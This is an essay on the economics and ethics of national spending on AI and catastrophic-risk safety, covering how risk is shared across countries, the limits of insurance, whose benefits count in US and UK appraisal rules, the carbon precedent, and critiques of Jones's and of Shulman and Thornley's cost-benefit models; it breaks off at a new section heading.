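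**Large but survivable disasters** affect most countries but hurt some much more than others. An engineered pandemic would probably repeat the pattern of 1918, with higher death rates where hospitals, vaccination and public administration are weak. A cyberattack that disabled payments and power might at first hurt rich countries more. British supermarkets would struggle to operate without computers, while a village market that trades in cash could open the next day. Countries that let AI agents operate electricity grids or move money would also have more to lose if the agents failed. But rich countries have more engineers and money for repairs, so the countries hit hardest at first may not be the ones that suffer the most damage in the end.

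**Extinction or permanent loss of control** is the class in which equal risk is most plausible. Extinction would kill everyone, whatever their country's income or health service. Loss of control is harder to judge because it could leave many people alive in a world they no longer govern, and there is no experience to show who would fare better. Treating people as equally at risk is a reasonable starting point because nobody has grounds for a better assumption.

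Shulman and Thornley assume equal risk for all global catastrophes, which they define as events that kill at least 5 billion people. They start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next 100 years: a 10% chance of existential catastrophe from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics, and a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war. Treating the three as independent, they calculate:

1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) ≈ 17%

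At a constant rate, a 17% risk over a century is about 1.85% per decade. They expect the world to have fewer than 9 billion people until 2035, so killing 5 billion would kill at least five-ninths of them. If everyone is equally likely to be among the dead, an American's risk is:

5/9 × 1.85% ≈ 1.03% per decade

Adjusting for people who will die of other causes first gives about 1%, roughly ten times the average American's risk of dying in a car accident. They use this figure in arguing for higher government spending. A rough average may be enough for that purpose because, as they point out, many of their conclusions hold as long as the risk exceeds some low value.

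The five-ninths step depends on the assumption more than it may seem to. If a catastrophe kills 5 billion people, 4 billion survive, and they may not be spread evenly across countries. If Americans died at half the world's average rate, their risk per decade would be about 0.5%. The assumption would be exactly right if every catastrophe killed everyone, in which case their risk would be 1.85%.

There is reason to expect an uneven pattern in all three cases. American cities would be among the first targets in a nuclear war with Russia, but the United States exports a lot of food, so it has a better chance than most countries of getting through the famine afterwards. Income would probably protect many Americans in a pandemic. A separate complication is that Ord's AI figure covers events that destroy humanity's long-term potential, some of which might not kill 5 billion people.

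The assumption that people in every country face equal risk holds for extinction, is a defensible default for permanent loss of control, and is probably wrong for disasters with billions of survivors. There is no reason to use it for local harms, and Shulman and Thornley do not. An error of a factor of two may not change their conclusion, but it matters more to a finance ministry estimating what fraction of a project's benefit goes to its own residents, because that fraction changes by the same factor.

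### Why countries cannot insure one another against a common shock

Countries can share earthquake losses because earthquakes strike in different places at different times. Caribbean governments have shared an insurance fund for earthquakes and hurricanes since 2007, and it paid Haiti about $40 million after the August 2021 earthquake. Barbados could afford to be in the same fund because the earthquake caused no damage there.

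Suppose 100 countries each face an independent 1% chance every year of losing €10 billion. On average, one country will have a loss each year. If each country pays €100 million a year into a pool, the pool will have €10 billion to cover it. In some years two or three countries will have losses, but a moderate reserve will cover the extra.

Now suppose the same 1% chance applies to a single event that hits all 100 countries at once. Each country's expected loss is still €100 million a year. But if the event happens, losses total €1 trillion and that year's contributions total €10 billion, so each country gets back 1% of what it lost. Even 50 years of saved contributions would cover only half the losses.

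The general rule depends on the correlation between losses, ρ, which is 0 when they are independent and 1 when they rise and fall together. If n countries face equally variable losses with variance σ² and share them equally, each country's variance becomes:

σ² × [(1 − ρ) ÷ n + ρ]

If losses are uncorrelated across 100 countries, pooling them cuts the standard deviation of each country's loss by 90%. With a correlation of 0.25, pooling cuts it by only about 50%, and adding more countries barely helps. With perfect correlation, pooling doesn't reduce the standard deviation at all.

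Insurance payouts are also less useful when every country needs the same goods at once. In April 2020 the World Trade Organization counted 80 countries and customs territories that had restricted exports because of Covid-19, mostly of medical goods. A payout does not help a health ministry buy masks if no one will sell them. Insurance would be useless against extinction, since no one would be left to pay or collect.

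Countries can pool the risk of some AI harms more than others. A single hacked portal is close to the earthquake case, and other countries can lend Australia money or experts. The PHP flaws threatened everyone on the same day but hurt some more than others, so insurance could spread some of the losses. In a worldwide engineered pandemic or a loss of control, a government cannot count on allies to compensate it later, so its protection has to come from lowering the chance of the event or preparing for it in advance.

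### The home share, calculated in two ways

The **home share**, *s*, is the fraction of the worldwide benefit of shared work that goes to the paying country's residents. For work that prevents deaths, it depends on how many residents a country has, how much the work lowers each resident's risk, and what value the analysis gives to each death avoided:

s = (home population × fall in risk per resident × value per death avoided) ÷ (the same product added up over all countries)

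If the work lowers everyone's risk equally, as it would for extinction, and every death counts the same, then *s* is the country's share of world population.

Officials often price deaths using the value of a statistical life, which is the amount of money they assign to small reductions in the risk of death, expressed per death avoided. This value tends to be higher in richer countries because people there can pay more for safety. If it rises in exact proportion to income per head, multiplying it by population gives a total proportional to the country's GDP, and *s* becomes roughly the country's share of world GDP.

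The table uses approximate 2025 figures from UN population estimates and the International Monetary Fund, with GDP at market exchange rates. The world had about 8.2 billion people and a GDP of about $117 trillion that year. The low-income country in the table is the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

| Country | Population | *s* with deaths counted equally | *s* with deaths priced by income | Second figure ÷ first |
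|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 347 million | 4.2% | 26% | 6.2 |
| United Kingdom | 70 million | 0.85% | 3.4% | 4 |
| India | 1.46 billion | 18% | 3.5% | 0.2 |
| DR Congo | 113 million | 1.4% | 0.07% | 0.05 |

The last column shows each country's income per head relative to the world average. Pricing lives by income therefore makes Britain and India appear to have almost equal stakes in preventing human extinction, although India has about 21 times as many people. It also values an American life at about 30 times an Indian one and about 125 times a Congolese one.

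The choice of method does not change how many people the work saves. If a project prevents 10,000 expected deaths, spread evenly across the world's population, about 420 of them are American, 85 British, 1,800 Indian and 140 Congolese under either method.

How officials value foreign deaths changes the American share of the worldwide benefit, but not the benefit to Americans. If American officials value each American death avoided at $10 million, avoiding the 420 American deaths is worth $4.2 billion. If they value every death in the world at the same amount, the worldwide benefit is $100 billion and the American share is 4.2%. If they instead adjust the value of foreign deaths for foreign incomes, the worldwide benefit falls to about $16 billion and the American share rises to 26%.

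Mixing the two methods can produce large errors. If an analyst multiplies a worldwide benefit of $100 billion from one study by a US share of 26% from another, the estimated benefit to Americans is $26 billion, about six times too high. The same mistake for India would make the domestic benefit about a fifth of what it should be. Anyone who quotes a home share should therefore state how deaths are valued in the worldwide total behind it.

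GDP share is also a sensible first estimate of how purely economic damage would be spread, and this use requires no judgement about the value of lives. If a cyberattack destroys the same percentage of every country's income, the United States bears 26% of the financial loss because it has 26% of the world's income. Countries that depend more on digital services would probably lose a larger percentage. The 26% figure uses market exchange rates. Correcting for lower prices in poorer countries reduces the American share of world GDP to about 15% and raises India's to between 8% and 9%.

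For large disasters that people can survive, a country's share of world population needs an adjustment for vulnerability. If work against engineered pandemics lowers an American's risk by a third as much as the average person's, because Americans already have better protection, the American share of the lives saved falls from 4.2% to 1.4%. If it lowers a Congolese resident's risk by twice the average, DR Congo's share rises from 1.4% to 2.8%. These multipliers are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for AI. Death rates in the 1918 flu pandemic varied thirtyfold across countries, which suggests that the real differences could be larger.

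## Deciding whose benefits count in a national budget

A project that prevents 10,000 deaths, spread evenly over the world's population, saves about 85 people in Britain. Whether a British official should count 85 lives or 10,000 depends on who has **standing**, meaning whose gains and losses the analyst includes. In 1986, the policy scholars Dale Whittington and Duncan MacRae borrowed the term from law, where a judge won't hear a case from someone without standing, however strong the case is.

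Standing (whose benefits count) can determine whether a project passes a cost-benefit test even when the risk estimate is imprecise. Suppose the project costs £1 billion and the official values each death avoided at £2 million. The benefit is £170 million to British residents and £20 billion to the world, so the project fails if only residents count and passes if everyone does. Both results would hold even if the official's estimate of the risk were five times too high or too low.

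### The rules in Washington and London

American agencies analyse regulations under Circular A-4, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) first issued in September 2003. The 2003 version required agencies to focus on benefits and costs to US citizens and residents. If they also assessed effects beyond the country's borders, they had to report them separately, so those effects did not change the main total.

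OMB (2023) replaced the circular that November, after public comment and an outside peer review. The new circular still focused mainly on citizens and residents, but it allowed agencies to count effects on noncitizens abroad in some situations. OIRA, the part of OMB that reviews regulations, explained why in *Biden-Harris Administration Releases Final Guidance to Improve Regulatory Analysis*. Other countries may respond when the United States regulates a problem that crosses borders. Harm to foreigners can also be a useful stand-in for harm to American bases, diplomacy or security that is hard to measure directly. And governments find it easier to agree on compatible regulations if they analyse them the same way.

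All three of those reasons concern benefits to Americans. OIRA's remaining reason was consistency, since agencies had long counted costs to foreign shareholders. If a testing rule costs an AI company $100 million and foreigners own 30% of its shares, American owners bear only $70 million, but agencies usually count the full $100 million. An agency that counts foreigners' costs but not their benefits makes the rule look worse than it would if the agency counted both or neither.

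An agency that used a global total also had to give a separate estimate for US citizens and residents, unless it could not do so with reasonable accuracy (Febrizio, Hay and Xie, 2025, *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*). The economist W. Kip Viscusi, who reviewed the draft for OMB, had recommended reporting domestic benefits whenever an agency reported global ones. Reporting both is good practice because readers who disagree about whose benefits count can each find the number they need.

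The new circular applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to most final rules only from January 2025. OMB rescinded it in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 version.

Circular A-4 covers regulation, but an AI safety institute's budget is spending, which has its own guidance. OMB's *Circular No. A-94 Revised* (1992) also required analysts of federal programmes to focus on US citizens and list effects abroad separately. The *BCA Guidance* asked applicants for American transport grants to measure how much better off a project would make US residents as a whole. But no circular binds Congress, which can fund shared work for any reason.

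The British rule is narrower than the 2023 American one. Departments that propose significant spending must follow the UK government's *The Green Book (2026)*, which limits every appraisal to "all residents of the United Kingdom". Visitors and potential residents don't count. Officials may sometimes include people living abroad, but the book's example is service personnel posted overseas, who already have a tie to Britain.

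Aid is the exception, because officials who appraise aid to a foreign country must include its costs and benefits for the people there. If Britain spent £1 million from its aid budget on training an incident-response team in Kenya, the appraisal would include the benefits to Kenyans. But if the AI Security Institute spent the same sum on free testing software, the appraisal would normally leave out the benefits to Kenyans who downloaded it.

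British ministers still have more room to fund shared work than the residents rule suggests. The Green Book is a method for comparing ways to reach an objective, and ministers choose the objective. If they decide that Britain should help reduce global AI risk, an option that fails to do so cannot count as value for money, however cheap it is. The UK government also considers national security effects generally impossible to express in money, so officials may describe an important benefit of AI testing in words in the appraisal. However, they cannot normally justify the spending by counting foreign lives among its benefits.

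### What happened with carbon

The closest precedent is the social cost of carbon, a dollar estimate of the damage from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. American agencies have used it to value rules that cut emissions. A tonne emitted in the United States warms the whole planet, so most of the damage falls on people in other countries.

The Obama administration's first government-wide estimate, in 2010, put the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide at $21, including damage outside the United States. The officials who produced it suggested that between 7% and 23% of the damage was domestic. In 2017 President Trump disbanded their group and told agencies to follow the 2003 circular, so the Environmental Protection Agency began to count only damage to the United States. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, compared the two approaches in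 2020.

The table gives the main values for a tonne emitted in 2020. The Biden figures are in 2020 dollars and the earlier ones in 2018 dollars, which makes little difference. The discount rate is the percentage by which analysts reduce the value of a benefit for each year it is delayed.

| Administration | Value per tonne | Whose damage counts | Discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obama, 2016 | $50 | Everyone's | 3% |
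| Trump, from 2017 | $7 | United States only | 3% |
| Trump, from 2017, alternative rate | $1 | United States only | 7% |
| Biden, 2021 | $51 | Everyone's | 3% |
| Biden, 2023 | $190 | Everyone's | 2% |
| Trump, 2025 | No standard value | – | – |

In May 2025 the US Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) told agencies to stop putting a money value on damage from greenhouse gases unless a law required it. This goes further than excluding damage to foreigners, because it also removes most of the damage to Americans from the calculation.

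The estimate fell from $50 to $7 because EPA counted only damage to the United States. Its economists used three existing climate models. Two divided the world into regions, which made it fairly simple to separate out American damage. The third did not, so EPA assumed that 10% of the damage it projected fell on the United States. The further drop from $7 to $1 came from a higher discount rate, and the rise from $51 to $190 came from a lower discount rate and newer research. Comparing $1 with $190 therefore greatly exaggerates the effect of counting damage to other countries.

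The argument for the domestic figure was partly legal. Legal Planet's *Whose Benefits Count?* (2014) notes that the Clean Air Act, under which EPA regulates carbon, clearly focuses on how pollution affects the United States. It also cites the legal scholars Eric Posner and Jonathan Masur, who argued that counting foreign benefits was a policy decision, not a matter of economic method. Supporters of the domestic figure added that Americans would bear most of the cost of the rules and that agencies did not count foreigners equally in other policy areas.

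Supporters of the global figure replied that if every country ignored the damage it did abroad, all of them would emit too much. They also said the $7 figure left out indirect harm to Americans through trade, migration and conflict. The courts did not settle the matter. In 2016 a federal appeals court allowed the Energy Department to count global damage in a rule on commercial refrigerators. In 2020 a federal judge in California struck down a rollback of methane rules, partly because the government had counted only domestic damage.

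The most interesting argument for the global figure does not require any concern for foreigners. If the United States counts the harm it does abroad, other countries may do the same and cut emissions that harm Americans. Suppose each tonne the United States cuts leads other countries to cut k more tonnes. Then:

benefit to Americans per tonne = $7 × (1 + k)

This reaches $50 when k is about 6.1. The researchers Trevor Houser and Kate Larsen compared countries' climate pledges in 2021 and found that others had promised 6.1 to 6.8 tonnes of cuts for each tonne the United States promised. However, k includes only cuts that other countries make because of American ones, and many would have cut emissions anyway. If all the promised cuts were a response to the United States, self-interest alone would justify using the global figure. If only a tenth were, the benefit to Americans would be about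 $11. If other countries cut less because the United States was cutting more, k would be negative and the benefit would fall below $7.

Since 2009, Britain has avoided deciding whose benefits count by valuing carbon at what it costs to meet the country's climate targets, which gave a central value of £241 a tonne for 2020. Officials don't have to divide the damage between residents and foreigners, because Parliament's choice of target has already settled how much to cut. AI safety has no comparable target. It also has no common unit of risk like the tonne of carbon, which is the same everywhere, so governments would find it harder to tell whether others were responding.

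### The case for putting residents first

The carbon dispute was about law and strategy, but it also raises the ethical question of whether a government should give its own residents' interests extra weight. **National partiality** is the view that it should. Its defenders usually rely on three premises: taxpayers have consented to spending for their own benefit, a government is their agent, and people who share a country have special ties.

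People have to pay taxes, so the government should spend the money on purposes they would accept, and they expect protection for themselves in return. This is a good reason not to give away half the budget, but it doesn't support giving foreigners no weight at all, since voters in most rich countries have accepted aid budgets for decades. If consent is what matters, foreigners should get as much weight as taxpayers would agree to, which is probably small but above zero.

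The agency argument for favouring residents is that a government acts for them much as a lawyer acts for a client, and a lawyer who gave equal weight to the other side would be a bad one. But a lawyer may not help a client poison a neighbour's well, so the comparison justifies loyalty only within limits.

One argument for giving residents' benefits more weight is that residents obey the same laws, pay for the same services and depend on one another in ways that they don't depend on strangers abroad. Most people think similar ties justify doing more for one's family. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler has described the main objection, which is that such ties can make unfairness worse. When people in a rich country owe each other more, those who already have the most get extra help, and people outside the group have a weaker claim on them.

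Robert Goodin begins *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?* (1988) by observing that governments often treat their own citizens worse than foreigners, which is awkward for the view that governments should favour their own citizens. They can tax and conscript citizens in ways they may not do to people abroad, and they have more freedom to pollute their own country's air than a neighbour's. If nationality simply made everyone's duties stronger, governments would have to be more careful about harming citizens than about harming foreigners.

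Goodin argues that everyone has duties to everyone, and that dividing the work is the best way to carry them out. On a crowded beach, a swimmer in trouble is safer with one assigned lifeguard than with a hundred bathers who each expect someone else to help. States are like lifeguards, each responsible for the people assigned to it. On this view, a British official may put residents first because other people have their own governments. This justification does not apply to people whose state cannot protect them, and other countries share responsibility for them.

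David Miller, in *On Nationality* (1995), objected that a sensible division of the work would not make the poorest states responsible for the poorest people. He took this as a reason to think that national ties matter in themselves. A supporter of Goodin can accept the objection and conclude instead that rich states owe poor ones more. For AI, that conclusion would apply widely if, as the United Nations panel found, most countries lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. A government that cannot test a model is poorly placed to protect its people from it, even if its hospitals and courts work well.

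### The case for counting everyone

**Impartial concern** means giving the same weight to the same benefit, whoever receives it. The argument for it is that people have equal moral worth, so a death in Lagos is as bad as a death in Leeds. Nobody earns their nationality, so it cannot make a person's life less valuable. An official with a fixed sum should therefore spend it where it prevents the most harm. Peter Singer argued similarly in 1972 that distance makes no difference to the duty to prevent suffering when one can do so with little sacrifice.

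The impartialist argument is weakest where it moves from equal worth to equal responsibility. A parent can believe that all children matter equally and still buy shoes only for her own. Impartialists reply that officials are different from parents, and that a health minister who sent vaccines to her cousins first would lose her job. Partialists agree, but say she only has to be impartial among the people she serves, and the two sides still disagree about who those people are. I don't think either side can settle this by pointing to what public officials normally do.

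Another, narrower argument is that governments have a duty not to export harm. A government must stop activities on its territory from seriously injuring people elsewhere, even if it has no duty to help everyone equally. In the Trail Smelter case, sulphur fumes from a private smelter in British Columbia damaged farms in Washington State. In 1941 a tribunal held Canada responsible, ruling that no state may allow its territory to be used to cause serious injury of this kind in another state. A defender of national partiality can accept that ruling without giving up any of the three premises.

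### When the danger comes from a company at home

The two views can lead to opposite decisions in a country that hosts an AI developer. If a programme of inspections cost €10 million a year and prevented expected harm of €2 million at home and €40 million abroad, an official who counted only benefits to residents would reject it, while one who counted benefits to everyone would approve it.

But the premises behind partiality don't really support the rejection. Taxpayers cannot authorise their government to let others be harmed for their convenience, an agent's loyalty has limits, and special ties are a reason to give some people extra help, not to injure the rest. If the same €40 million of harm came from a developer in another country, partiality would give the official a much better reason to leave the matter to that country's government. Goodin's division of labour also suggests that responsibility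 lies with the country hosting the developer. Australia could protect its Medicare website, but it could not inspect the American training run behind the June breach.

The host government might object that the company caused the harm. That defence did not help Canada in the Trail Smelter arbitration, although the tribunal required clear and convincing evidence of serious injury. Officials can produce such evidence after a breach but not for a disaster that has never happened, so the precedent is weaker for the largest AI risks than for smaller ones.

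Counting everyone's benefits doesn't guarantee approval either. Suppose the inspections delay new models, and foreign users lose €35 million of benefits. The net gain abroad is then €5 million and the worldwide gain is €7 million, which is less than the programme's €10 million cost, so an impartial official would now reject it. The duty not to export harm might still require the programme, since the users who gain from an earlier release are not necessarily the people whose hospital records an AI agent steals. Who should pay for preventing the harm is a separate question.

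### Putting a weight on foreigners

A government doesn't have to choose between ignoring foreigners and counting them equally. The **weight on foreigners**, *w*, is how much it counts one unit of benefit abroad against one at home, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (equally):

value to the government = benefit at home + *w* × benefit abroad

If a project is worth £3 million at home and £97 million abroad, the home share, *s*, is 3%.

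| *w* | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 + 0 × 97 | 3 |
| 0.05 | 3 + 0.05 × 97 | 7.85 |
| 1 | 3 + 1 × 97 | 100 |

Counting a benefit to a foreigner at one-twentieth of the same benefit to a resident (*w* = 0.05) still strongly favors residents, but it more than doubles the project's value. If the project costs 5, it is worth funding at *w* = 0.05 but not at *w* = 0. If the same money could instead buy home-only work worth 6, an official should choose that work at *w* = 0 and the shared project at *w* = 0.05.

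Officials rarely need to agree on an exact weight. British appraisers already calculate switching values, which show how far an assumption would have to change to reverse a decision, and they could do the same for *w*:

switching value of *w* = (cost − benefit at home) ÷ benefit abroad

For the project that costs 5, the break-even weight is (5 − 3) ÷ 97, or about 0.02. Ministers can then ask whether a foreigner counts for at least a fiftieth as much as a resident, which is easier than choosing an exact weight. If they say yes, they should fund the project, whether the weight is 0.05 or 0.5.

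Past behaviour is not a very reliable guide to the weight governments give to benefits abroad. In 2005 the economists Wojciech Kopczuk, Joel Slemrod and Shlomo Yitzhaki calculated that the low level of United States aid could mean that the country valued the welfare of people in the poorest countries at as little as 1/2000 of an American's, or that it expected much of the aid to be wasted. Expected waste is a weaker reason to discount the foreign benefits of a free testing tool, because a corrupt official cannot take it away from its other users.

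A weight can also enter a calculation unnoticed. If an American analyst values lives in proportion to income, an Indian life already counts for about 1/30 of an American one, and applying a *w* of 0.05 reduces that to about 1/600. A government may have reasons to value lives by income, but it should know that applying *w* as well discounts the same people twice.

### When foreign safety comes back as security at home

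Some foreign benefits also protect residents. Attackers can use a hacked server in Poland to reach a British bank, and a laboratory in Nairobi can stop an engineered virus before it spreads to London. Such protection belongs in the analysis even when *w* is 0, because residents gain from it. The 2003 American circular and the Green Book both allow for it.

If each unit of benefit abroad brings *r* units of extra protection home, the formula becomes:

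value to the government = benefit at home + (*r* + *w*) × benefit abroad

With *r* at 0.02, the project worth 3 at home and 97 abroad is worth 4.94 to a government that cares only about residents. If the government also gives foreigners a weight of 0.05, the value is 9.79. (This assumes that the original 3 leaves out the returning protection. If it already includes it, *r* should be 0.)

A government may pay for protection abroad to make its own country safer or because it cares about foreigners, and these reasons can favour different projects. Protecting trading partners and connected networks does more for security at home, so a government with that aim might secure a bank in Frankfurt before a clinic in Kinshasa. A government concerned for foreigners themselves could easily choose the clinic, because its patients have less protection to begin with.

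*r* and *w* also need different kinds of support. Officials can look for evidence about *r*, for example by tracing how many attacks on British networks passed through foreign machines, but that evidence can't show what *w* should be. Security is the easier argument to make to a finance ministry, so an official who cares about foreigners may be tempted to exaggerate the security benefit, as OIRA's critics could suspect it of doing in 2023. If the budget lists the two separately, a later study can correct *r* without changing *w*. If *r* turns out to be 0.005 instead of 0.02, the project's value falls from 9.79 to about 8.3, and a government that has chosen a weight of 0.05 should still pay 5 for it.

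## Calculating what a country should spend for its own protection

A government that gives no weight to foreigners' lives still has a reason to pay for AI safety, because its own residents could die in an AI disaster. To judge whether the spending is justified on those grounds, an official multiplies the expected reduction in residents' deaths by the dollar value the government already places on preventing one death, then compares the result with the cost. Economists and philosophers have done this for the United States and concluded that it spends far too little. They make a strong case that the benefits would be large if the spending reduced the risk, but they have much weaker evidence that it would.

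### What a small reduction in risk is worth

The value of a statistical life is based on what people will pay for small changes in their own risk of dying. Economists estimate it from the extra wages employers have to pay for risky jobs, from what people spend on smoke alarms and bicycle helmets, or from surveys. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. This figure is not the price of any particular person's life, and it doesn't measure what someone would accept in exchange for certain death.

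American agencies use similar figures. Shulman and Thornley cite the Department of Transportation's main value for 2021, $11.8 million, and its range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies the method to AI, valuing a life at $10 million. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth $100,000 a person, which is more than a year of American GDP per person (about $85,000). The $100,000 protects a person's whole remaining life, perhaps 40 years, so it is more reasonable than a comparison with one year's GDP suggests. If the danger will arrive in the next 10 to 20 years, Jones suggests that people might reasonably pay 5–10% of their income each year to remove it.

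Estimates of what people will pay to avoid a risk come from their choices about risks of around 1 in 10,000, so applying them to a 1% risk, which is a hundred times larger, stretches the evidence. Someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid the small risk may be unable to pay $100,000 to avoid the large one. The amount people will pay per unit of risk should therefore fall as the total payment takes up more of their income, and a model has to allow for this.

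Jones also compares AI with Covid-19, which killed around 0.3% of Americans. The country gave up nearly 4% of GDP to limit the deaths, mostly by cutting back economic activity. If AI is at least as dangerous over the coming decade, a similar sacrifice might be worthwhile. Jones doesn't rely heavily on this comparison, and concedes that there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount. His earlier work with Robert Hall and Peter Klenow estimated a much higher willingness to pay, at 28% of GDP to avoid a death rate of 0.44%.

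The comparison helps show how much people value their lives, but not what the money would achieve. In 2020 people knew that staying at home reduced their chance of infection, but no finance ministry has an equally dependable way to reduce the chance of an AI catastrophe.

### Jones's model

Jones therefore builds a model in which the effect of spending is one of the unknowns. A typical person divides income, *y*, between consumption, *c*, and safety, *x*. At the end of a period lasting *T* years, everyone either dies or goes on living. The person chooses *x* to maximise:

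u(c) + [1 − δ(x)] × β × V, where c + x = y

Here u(c) is the satisfaction from consumption, δ(x) is the chance of extinction after spending *x*, V is the value of the rest of the person's life, and β reduces that value because it comes later. Each dollar given up hurts more as people get poorer. In Jones's version, halving someone's consumption makes losing another dollar four times as painful.

Spending lowers the risk along a curve:

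δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx)

Without any spending, the risk is δ₀, and spending can remove at most a fraction φ of it. *N* is the number of people paying, and α determines how quickly their money reduces the risk. Because α is hard to judge intuitively, Jones replaces it with ξ, the fraction of the removable risk that would disappear if the country spent an entire year's GDP on safety.

| Quantity | Central value | Range in the simulations |
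|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk with no safety spending (δ₀) | 1% | 0–2% |
| Fraction of the risk that is removable (φ) | 50% | 0–100% |
| Fraction of removable risk that a year's GDP removes (ξ) | 50% | 0–99% |
| Value of a statistical life | $10 million | $5–15 million |
| Years until the danger arrives (T) | 10 | 5–20 |

It is worth spending something, on this model, if approximately:

ξ × T × WTP > 1

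WTP is the willingness to pay to remove all the removable risk, measured in years of income. A 40-year-old will have fewer years left after ten years, so Jones reduces the value of a life from 180 times annual consumption to about 120. If half of a 1% risk is removable, WTP is 0.005 × 120 = 0.6 years' income. The left-hand side is then 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, well over 1, and the best spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. If the starting risk is 0.1%, the left-hand side is 0.3 and the best spending is zero. It is also zero if the risk is 1% but the money is only a fifth as effective.

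Because the inputs are so uncertain, Jones ran the model 10 million times, drawing each input at random from its range, with every value equally likely. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65.1% of runs and zero in 33.1%. A small budget, above zero but below 1% of GDP, was best in fewer than 2% of runs. When Jones allowed risks of up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7% of GDP and the share of runs at zero fell to 12.8%.

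These results exclude any value people place on future generations. If people also care about a future population the size of today's, the central result almost doubles, from 15.8% to 29.5%.

### Checking the answer against the value of a life

The central result has a problem, because the programme costs about four times as much as it is worth at the value of life Jones starts from. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs the average American about $134,000 at current incomes. According to Jones's table of results, this lowers the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million a life, that fall of 0.33 percentage points is worth about $33,000.

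The mismatch seems to come from how the model counts time. Ten years of spending accumulate to lower the risk, but the formula counts the lost consumption as if people gave it up for only one year. Meanwhile it measures the value of their remaining lives in years of consumption. If the sacrifice counts in every year, *T* drops out of the condition, which becomes roughly:

ξ × WTP > 1

With the central values, the left-hand side is now 0.3, so the optimal amount to spend is zero. (Without the approximation it is about 0.4, which is still too low to justify any spending.) In an approximate calculation over Jones's ranges, some spending is optimal in about 15% of cases, compared with 67% in his simulations.

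So neither the 8% average nor the "at least 1% in most scenarios" in the March 2025 working paper is a safe basis for a budget. But the correction doesn't show that AI safety spending is a waste of money. With the other central values unchanged, it becomes worthwhile once the extinction risk over the decade exceeds about 2.4%, and many researchers would put the risk at least that high. The central value of ξ is also questionable. It implies that removing half of the removable risk would take about $29 trillion, and under the curve the first billion can be only slightly more effective than the average billion. A government that spends very little now could have much better options for its first billion.

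Jones's model also has only one country, the United States. No other government spends anything, develops AI or reacts to what the United States does. In the formula, the effect depends on total spending, αNx, so a country with a fifth as many people would achieve much less by giving up the same share of its income. Even if the 8% were right for the United States, Britain and Singapore could not calculate what they should spend by multiplying it by their own GDP.

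### A $400 billion programme

Shulman and Thornley assess whether a list of projects passes an ordinary cost-benefit test, without trying to find the best level of spending. They start from their estimate of a 17% risk of global catastrophe this century, or about 1.85% per decade.

The projects include prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, safer laboratories, a network that monitors wastewater for new pathogens, nuclear arms control, and research on AI safety and governance. Shulman and Thornley expect them to cost less than $400 billion over ten years. They assume that the projects together lower the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points, or about a twentieth of the total risk.

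The rest is arithmetic. If a catastrophe kills at least five-ninths of humanity, a fall of 0.1 points in its probability lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points. For 330 million people that comes to 181,500 expected deaths avoided. At $7 million each, the bottom of the official range, this is worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then assume that the government pays everything at the start and gets the benefit only after ten years, and they discount it at 7% a year:

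$1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ ≈ $646 billion

Some of this benefit goes to Americans not yet born. About 80% of the years of life saved belong to people already alive, so if the government counts only them, the benefit is about $517 billion. The programme still passes narrowly, but on these assumptions it would fail if it lowered the risk by 0.07 points instead of 0.1.

Shulman and Thornley chose most of their assumptions to count against their own conclusion. They think 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate of the effect. With that figure, the Transportation Department's main value of life, and a 3% discount rate, the benefits to all Americans come to about $8 trillion, over 20 times the cost.

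Shulman and Thornley also calculate the benefit in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which count years of life weighted by health, because health economists might object that medical budgets usually put a lower price on life. At $100,000 per QALY, the benefit is about $412 billion, only just above the cost. American researchers often cite $50,000, which would halve the benefit and leave it below the cost of the package. Shulman and Thornley call that threshold arbitrary and out of date, and they believe many of the individual projects would still be worth funding under it.

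The calculation depends on the 0.1-point reduction in risk, which Shulman and Thornley support with a thought experiment. They imagine a huge number of worlds that differ only in ways that today's evidence leaves open, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This clarifies the claim but isn't evidence for it. The effect they assume is also about 20 times what the same $400 billion would achieve with Jones's central values. Some of the gap arises because their package covers three kinds of catastrophe and Jones's covers one, but most of it comes from a disagreement about how much spending reduces risk.

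### How little of it is about AI

Shulman and Thornley's itemised package totals $319.6 billion. About 94% of that is for biosecurity, mainly the pandemic plans in the Biden administration's 2023 budget request, extended to ten years, and a waste-water monitoring network costing $122 billion. AI safety and governance get up to $10 billion, or 3%, and nuclear risk gets about the same.

The balance is very different in the risk estimates, where AI contributes 10 of the 18 percentage points behind the 17% figure. But the programme tested in the paper was mostly for pandemics, and the paper doesn't break down how much of the 0.1 points comes from each part. The result therefore doesn't justify a large AI budget, although a reader could think it does because AI is the largest risk.

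The pandemic projects may be worth funding even without counting the risk of a catastrophe worse than Covid-19. One estimate put the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad seem to happen about once a century. Lowering the annual chance from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, which Shulman and Thornley say is more than the pandemic projects cost. AI has no comparable record of past disasters to calculate from, so the $10 billion for AI has to be assessed separately.

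Shulman and Thornley also argued that AI projects were likely to be good value because they received so little funding. They put worldwide spending on catastrophic AI risk at under $100 million a year. Britain's institute alone now costs nearly that much. Some cheap and useful work probably remains, but part of what was neglected then now has funding.

### Counting residents' moral concerns

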